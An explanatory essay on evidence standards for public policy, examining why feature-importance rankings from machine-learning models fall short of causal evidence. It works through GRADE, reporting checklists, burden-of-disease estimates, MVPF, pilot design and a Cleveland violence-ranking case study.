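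In health, the World Health Organization and many other bodies use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for biased studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs of unpublished results, or indirectness, meaning the studies looked at something other than the question at hand. They can raise it if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

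A survey-based ranking would start at low certainty under GRADE and would probably lose another level for indirectness, because it ranks conditions rather than the programmes a funding decision is about. A large SHAP value could not raise the rating, because it mixes the size of an association with how widely the feature varies. Neither GRADE nor the education tiers has a category for feature importance.

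### What researchers should report

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a study must disclose. A study can follow one perfectly and still be weak, but readers will find its weaknesses more easily.

Collins, Moons and colleagues published the main checklist for clinical prediction models in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024). It has 27 items and replaced a 2015 version, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, which excluded studies of the causes of disease. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* recommends the updated checklist and uses an example from kidney medicine to explain why a prediction model should not be used to study causes. Doctors can estimate a patient's risk of kidney failure from a formula that includes a urine test. If they enter a lower test result to see what treatment would achieve, the new estimate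 is probably wrong, because the formula describes differences between patients, not the effect of changing one patient's result.

*REFORMS* (2023) is a broader checklist, with 32 items for any research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. Some of its items concern data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training and makes a model look more accurate than it is. The Ethiopian insurance study may have had this problem.

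A third checklist, TARGET, is for researchers who want a causal answer without running a trial. JAMA published it in September 2025, according to CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*. As Cashin, Hansford and colleagues explain in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, researchers first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, called the target trial. They specify who could join, what each group would receive, when follow-up would start and end, what outcome they would measure, which comparison they want and what they must assume. Then they explain how they matched each part to the data and report how much the results change under other assumptions.

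TARGET's most useful requirement for a ranking is that researchers describe the treatments in enough detail for someone to carry them out. Researchers can't describe "the percentage of residents below 150% of the poverty line" as a treatment without choosing a way to lower it, such as cash payments or a job scheme. They would then be studying the effect of that programme rather than of the poverty rate itself.

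Cashin and colleagues wrote the checklist for trials that assign individuals, so a study of whole neighbourhoods would have to adapt it. They also say reviewers should not use it to score a study's quality.

Some researchers, such as Liu and Yu (2026) in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, want to give rankings more weight. They point out that earlier studies have proposed dozens of reasons why new policies spread between governments, while practitioners mostly want to know the few that matter most. They suggest putting the rival factors in one model and using feature importance to choose between them. As safeguards, they want theory to guide the choice of features and conventional causal methods to test the relationships the model finds.

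They also state that predictive power is necessary but not sufficient for a causal relationship. But researchers who tested only the highest-ranked factors would miss causes that predict poorly, such as smoking in Marmot's example. Researchers can reasonably use a ranking to add candidates to a list for causal research, but a low rank is a bad reason to remove one.

### Risk factors ranked by the harm they cause

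Some organisations build rankings specifically to inform policy. The Global Burden of Disease study, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, ranks risk factors by the years of healthy life that people lose because of them. For each risk, the researchers combine studies of how much it raises the chance of a disease, estimate how many people are exposed to it, and compare this with a world in which everyone has the safest level of exposure. In the simplest case, where people are either exposed or not, the share of disease due to the risk is

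$$\text{PAF} = \frac{p(RR - 1)}{1 + p(RR - 1)}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of people exposed, and $RR$ is the relative risk, or how many times more likely the disease is among exposed people. PAF stands for population attributable fraction. Three invented risks show how it behaves:

| Risk | Share of people exposed | Relative risk | Share of disease due to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 5% | 4 | 13% |
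| Common and moderate | 50% | 1.5 | 20% |
| Universal and moderate | 100% | 1.5 | 33% |

The universal risk ranks first here, but it would score zero in a SHAP ranking because it does not vary. The formula can account for it because the relative risk comes from other populations in which some people are not exposed. Researchers can use this method to include the kind of shared cause that worried Rose.

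In the estimates for 2021, particulate air pollution accounted for 8.0% of the years of healthy life lost worldwide, high blood pressure for 7.8% and smoking for 5.7%. The uncertainty intervals for the top two were each more than two points wide, so their order could easily be reversed. The shares of different risks can overlap, which avoids the problem that Frakt and colleagues found with shares that must add up to 100%.

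The ranking still rests on the strong assumption that the relative risks are causal effects, though many come from observational studies. It compares outcomes with those in a world free of the risk, which no programme can deliver, and it does not include costs. It also leaves out poverty as a risk, so it cannot help a council choose between spending on poverty and, say, housing.

In 2022 the same institute introduced burden-of-proof ratings, which grade how convincing the evidence is for each pair of risk and disease. Researchers combine the studies and measure how much they disagree. They then take the estimate closest to "no effect" that is still consistent with the evidence, average it over typical levels of exposure, and convert it to stars. One star means that, by this cautious estimate, there may be no effect. Two stars mean the estimate is a rise in risk of up to 15%, three mean 15%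 to 50%, four mean 50% to 85%, and five mean more than 85%. Smoking has five stars for lung cancer, while unprocessed red meat has two for heart disease.

Disagreement between studies can lower a risk's star rating even if the average effect is the same. Suppose the average relative risk across studies is 1.5. If the standard deviation of the log relative risk across studies is 0.05, the cautious estimate is a rise of about 38%, which earns three stars. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the estimate is about 8%, which earns two.

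This method handles disagreement between studies better than errors the studies share. The researchers adjust for recorded weaknesses, such as a study's failure to control for an obvious confounder. But if every study missed the same hidden condition, their results could agree closely and the risk would get more stars than it should.

### Programmes ranked by what they return

The economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser rank programmes instead of factors. For each one they calculate the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

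$$\text{MVPF} = \frac{\text{value of the programme to the people who receive it}}{\text{cost to the government, after later savings and extra tax}}.$$

Three invented programmes, each with a starting cost of $100 per person, show how the ratio works:

| Programme | Value to recipients | Later savings and extra tax | Net cost | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash that changes nothing else | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1 |
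| Preschool that raises later earnings | $150 | $50 | $50 | 3 |
| Child health care that raises them more | $200 | $110 | −$10 | Infinite |

When a programme pays for itself, economists call its marginal value of public funds (MVPF) infinite. In 2020 Hendren and Sprung-Keyser published estimates for 133 policy changes in the United States over half a century. Spending on the health and education of children from low-income families had the highest MVPFs, averaging above 5. Most policies for adults had MVPFs between about 0.5 and 2.

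Comparing what the same public dollar buys in different programmes comes close to what Cain and Watts wanted. The comparison depends on causal estimates of each programme's effects, often from trials or natural experiments. For programmes aimed at children, researchers may have to project lifetime earnings from school results, and a small error can change the net cost a great deal. They also have to decide how much recipients value non-cash help.

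Rankings by MVPF do not account for whose gain matters more. A government choosing between a policy with an MVPF of 1 for poor families and one with an MVPF of 1.5 for middle-income families should prefer the first if it values a dollar for poor families more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar for middle-income families. The 133 policies are also ones that researchers had been able to study, so a policy can be missing because nobody has measured it.

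### A test for a feature-importance ranking

None of these standards or methods is a test for feature-importance rankings. The following seven questions, which are not an official standard, combine their requirements with the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Question | A sufficient answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the decision? | A named programme, place, budget and alternative use of the money |
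| 2. Does it need a prediction or a causal effect? | A prediction if a programme is known to work and the choice is where to send it; otherwise a causal effect |
| 3. Can anyone change the factor? | A body with the power to change it, and an estimate of how far |
| 4. Does changing the factor change the outcome? | A causal estimate, with its assumptions and a sensitivity analysis |
| 5. What does the programme achieve, and at what cost? | An effect per unit of money, from a trial or a good natural experiment |
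| 6. How certain is the rank? | Similar ranks from equally accurate models, other sensible sets of columns and fresh samples |
| 7. Do the results apply here? | Similar people, conditions and delivery, or a local test |

Some decisions do not require all seven answers. A city that already knows a programme works and only wants to know where to send it can skip questions 3, 4 and 6. It should instead check whether the model chooses better places than a simple rule, as Han did by comparing a model with median income.

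A good trial of the programme itself can also make it unnecessary to answer questions 3 and 4. The Philadelphia trial tested the greening of vacant lots directly, so a city could act on its results without a separate estimate of how vacancy affects violence. But even a perfect answer to question 4 would not establish the programme's effect or cost, as the food-crisis study showed for conflict.

Question 6 applies only if the rank is part of the argument. Once analysts have the effects and costs of several programmes, they can compare the programmes directly, and each factor's rank in the model no longer matters.

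### Matching the evidence to the commitment

Weak evidence can justify a small, reversible step and still be too weak for a large one. Suppose a national programme would cost $100 million and produce benefits worth $250 million if it works, and nothing if it does not. A pilot would cost $3 million. It would correctly approve a programme that works 80% of the time, and would wrongly approve a useless one 5% of the time. The average net gain depends on how likely the programme is to work:

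| Chance that the programme works | Fund it now | Run the pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$75 million | $4.5 million |
| 30% | −$25 million | $29.5 million |
| 70% | $75 million | $79.5 million |
| 90% | $125 million | $104.5 million |

If a programme has a 30% chance of working, funding it nationally loses money on average, but the pilot is a good investment. Above about 74%, funding the programme at once is better, because the pilot would stop a good programme one time in five. A high SHAP rank alone cannot show that a programme has a 74% chance of working.

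American education grants have followed a similar principle. Under the federal Education Innovation and Research programme, applicants with only a good rationale could seek small early-phase grants, while the largest grants, for expanding a scheme, required strong evidence. Applied to rankings, the principle gives roughly these steps:

| Commitment | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| New data or a causal study | An accurate model and a ranking that is stable across reasonable choices |
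| A pilot with a comparison group | Also a factor that someone can change, a believable mechanism and a rough cost |
| A citywide programme, in phases | A good trial or natural experiment of a similar programme in a similar place |
| National or hard-to-reverse spending | Consistent causal results from several places, with costs, and continued evaluation |

Under a related rule in the Magenta Book, evaluators should collect more data when a programme is expensive, cannot be undone or might cause harm, because mistakes then do more damage. They should also calculate beforehand whether the study will be large enough to detect a useful effect.

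### The Cleveland violence ranking

Pear and colleagues' policy brief advised policymakers to consider more socioeconomic support for the neighbourhoods with the most violent crime. The test gives these results:

| Question | Answer for Cleveland |
|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Unclear. "Socioeconomic support" could mean cash, job training or help with rent, which have different costs and effects. |
| 2. Prediction or causal effect | Both. Choosing neighbourhoods needs a prediction, and choosing the type of support needs a causal effect. |
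| 3. Can anyone change the factor? | Partly. Governments can reduce poverty and repair poor-quality buildings. The percentage of white residents is not something a programme should try to change. |
| 4. Causal estimate | None. The researchers offered the ranking only as a source of hypotheses. |
| 5. Programme effect and cost | None for socioeconomic support. Trials in Philadelphia provide effects for repairing houses and both effects and costs for cleaning up lots. |
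| 6. Certainty of the rank | Weak. Poverty ties for fourth place for all violent crime and is not in the top ten for violence with a firearm. |
| 7. Applies here | Uncertain. The data end in 2019, and the main results come from one city. |

The ranking therefore does not justify a citywide programme of socioeconomic support. The city may not even need the ranking to choose the neighbourhoods, because the police already record where violence is worst. A model would have to do better than an average of several years of police figures.

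Repairing run-down buildings is the best candidate for a pilot. The density of such buildings ranked first for firearm violence in Cleveland, the city could change that density, and similar repairs reduced gun assaults in Philadelphia. Most of this case comes from the Philadelphia result, and it would be nearly as strong if the density had ranked fifth in Cleveland.

The pilot would have to be fairly large. Suppose the city chose 60 clusters of run-down houses, repaired a random 30, and expected 20 gun assaults per cluster during the study without repairs, or 600 in each half. If the repairs cut assaults by 10%, the difference would be 60. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 34, the square root of 600 + 540. The study would find a statistically significant effect only about 43% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the city would need about two and a half times as many assaults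 in the data, from more clusters or a longer study. It would need still more if violence varied between clusters by more than chance, as it almost certainly does.

### The case against strict standards

A test like this one favours programmes that are easy to test. A city can randomly choose which abandoned houses to repair, but nobody can randomly assign a state's minimum wage, housing law or tax system to individual neighbourhoods. The Baby's First Years trial could test a monthly payment, but not the effect of ending poverty. If governments fund only what has passed a trial, small programmes will get the money because larger ones are hard to test, and families will go without help while researchers wait for results.

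Most public spending does not meet such standards either. Rehill and Biddle cite a 2021 report by Britain's National Audit Office, which found that 8% of the spending it examined was robustly evaluated and 64% was not evaluated at all. It would be unfair to require a trial for every new anti-poverty programme while existing budgets continue without one.

These are good arguments against relying only on trials, but they do not support using feature-importance rankings. Such rankings assign no importance to laws that apply everywhere and too little to causes that act through other features. Supporters of structural reform would do better to use other kinds of evidence.

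One option is to introduce a reform in stages. A city that cannot repair every house in the first year can choose the order by lottery. The houses still waiting serve as the comparison group, and all of them eventually get repaired. Oregon did something similar on a large scale in 2008, when it held a lottery because it had more Medicaid applicants than places. The lottery produced evidence that insurance reduces depression.

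The Magenta Book notes that staging works only if results appear before the later groups join. Repairs might affect gun assaults within months, but a child's schooling can take decades to affect earnings.

A pilot can also be too small to show what a full reform would do. Repairing one derelict house on a street with ten may change little, while repairing all ten may bring residents back. The Green Book allows for such "transformational change", in which small improvements accumulate until a system tips into a new state. It advises officials to value the projects together, since dividing the benefits between them would make no more sense than giving railway signals a share of the railway's benefits. Officials who expect a transformation must still explain their assumptions and support them with evidence.

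The Treasury has also responded to the complaint that project-by-project appraisal neglects places. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* describes plans for place-based business cases, which combine the different projects that one area needs.

When a reform cannot be assigned at random, researchers can look for natural experiments. States often change a law at different times, so researchers can compare trends in states that changed early with those that changed late. If only one city adopts a reform, they can build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other cities that followed the same path before the reform. They can also compare people on either side of a cut-off, as in the Wisconsin schools study. Each method needs its own assumptions, and governments often change several policies at once, as Morgan and Jung pointed out about school funding. The Magenta Book also describes methods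 for cases without a comparison group, such as checking each step in a theory of change against the evidence. Such methods can support a claim that a reform contributed to a result, but they cannot measure its effect precisely.

Sometimes waiting does more harm than being wrong. In the earlier example, if a pilot delayed the programme enough to lose a fifth of its benefits, funding it at once would be better whenever its chance of success was above about 56%, instead of 74%. GRADE allows for this kind of judgement by separating the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Panels can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence in some situations, such as when patients may otherwise die.

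A government can also pay for something because people need it or have a right to it, regardless of its effect on crime or test scores. Families need safe homes even if repairs do not reduce shootings. Such spending still depends on a causal claim, such as that repairs make homes safer or that food reduces hunger, but these claims are simple and easy to check. The Green Book accepts greater equality between groups or places as a reason for government action. A cash payment that changes nothing else still has an MVPF of 1 because the recipients get the money.

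The reason given for funding a programme affects how people will later judge it. If a council funds rent support because a model linked poverty to violence, voters may call it a failure when violence does not fall, even if fewer families lost their homes. If the council funds it to prevent evictions, it should count evictions. To decide where the support should go, it needs figures on who is behind with the rent, which a ranking of the predictors of violence does not contain.
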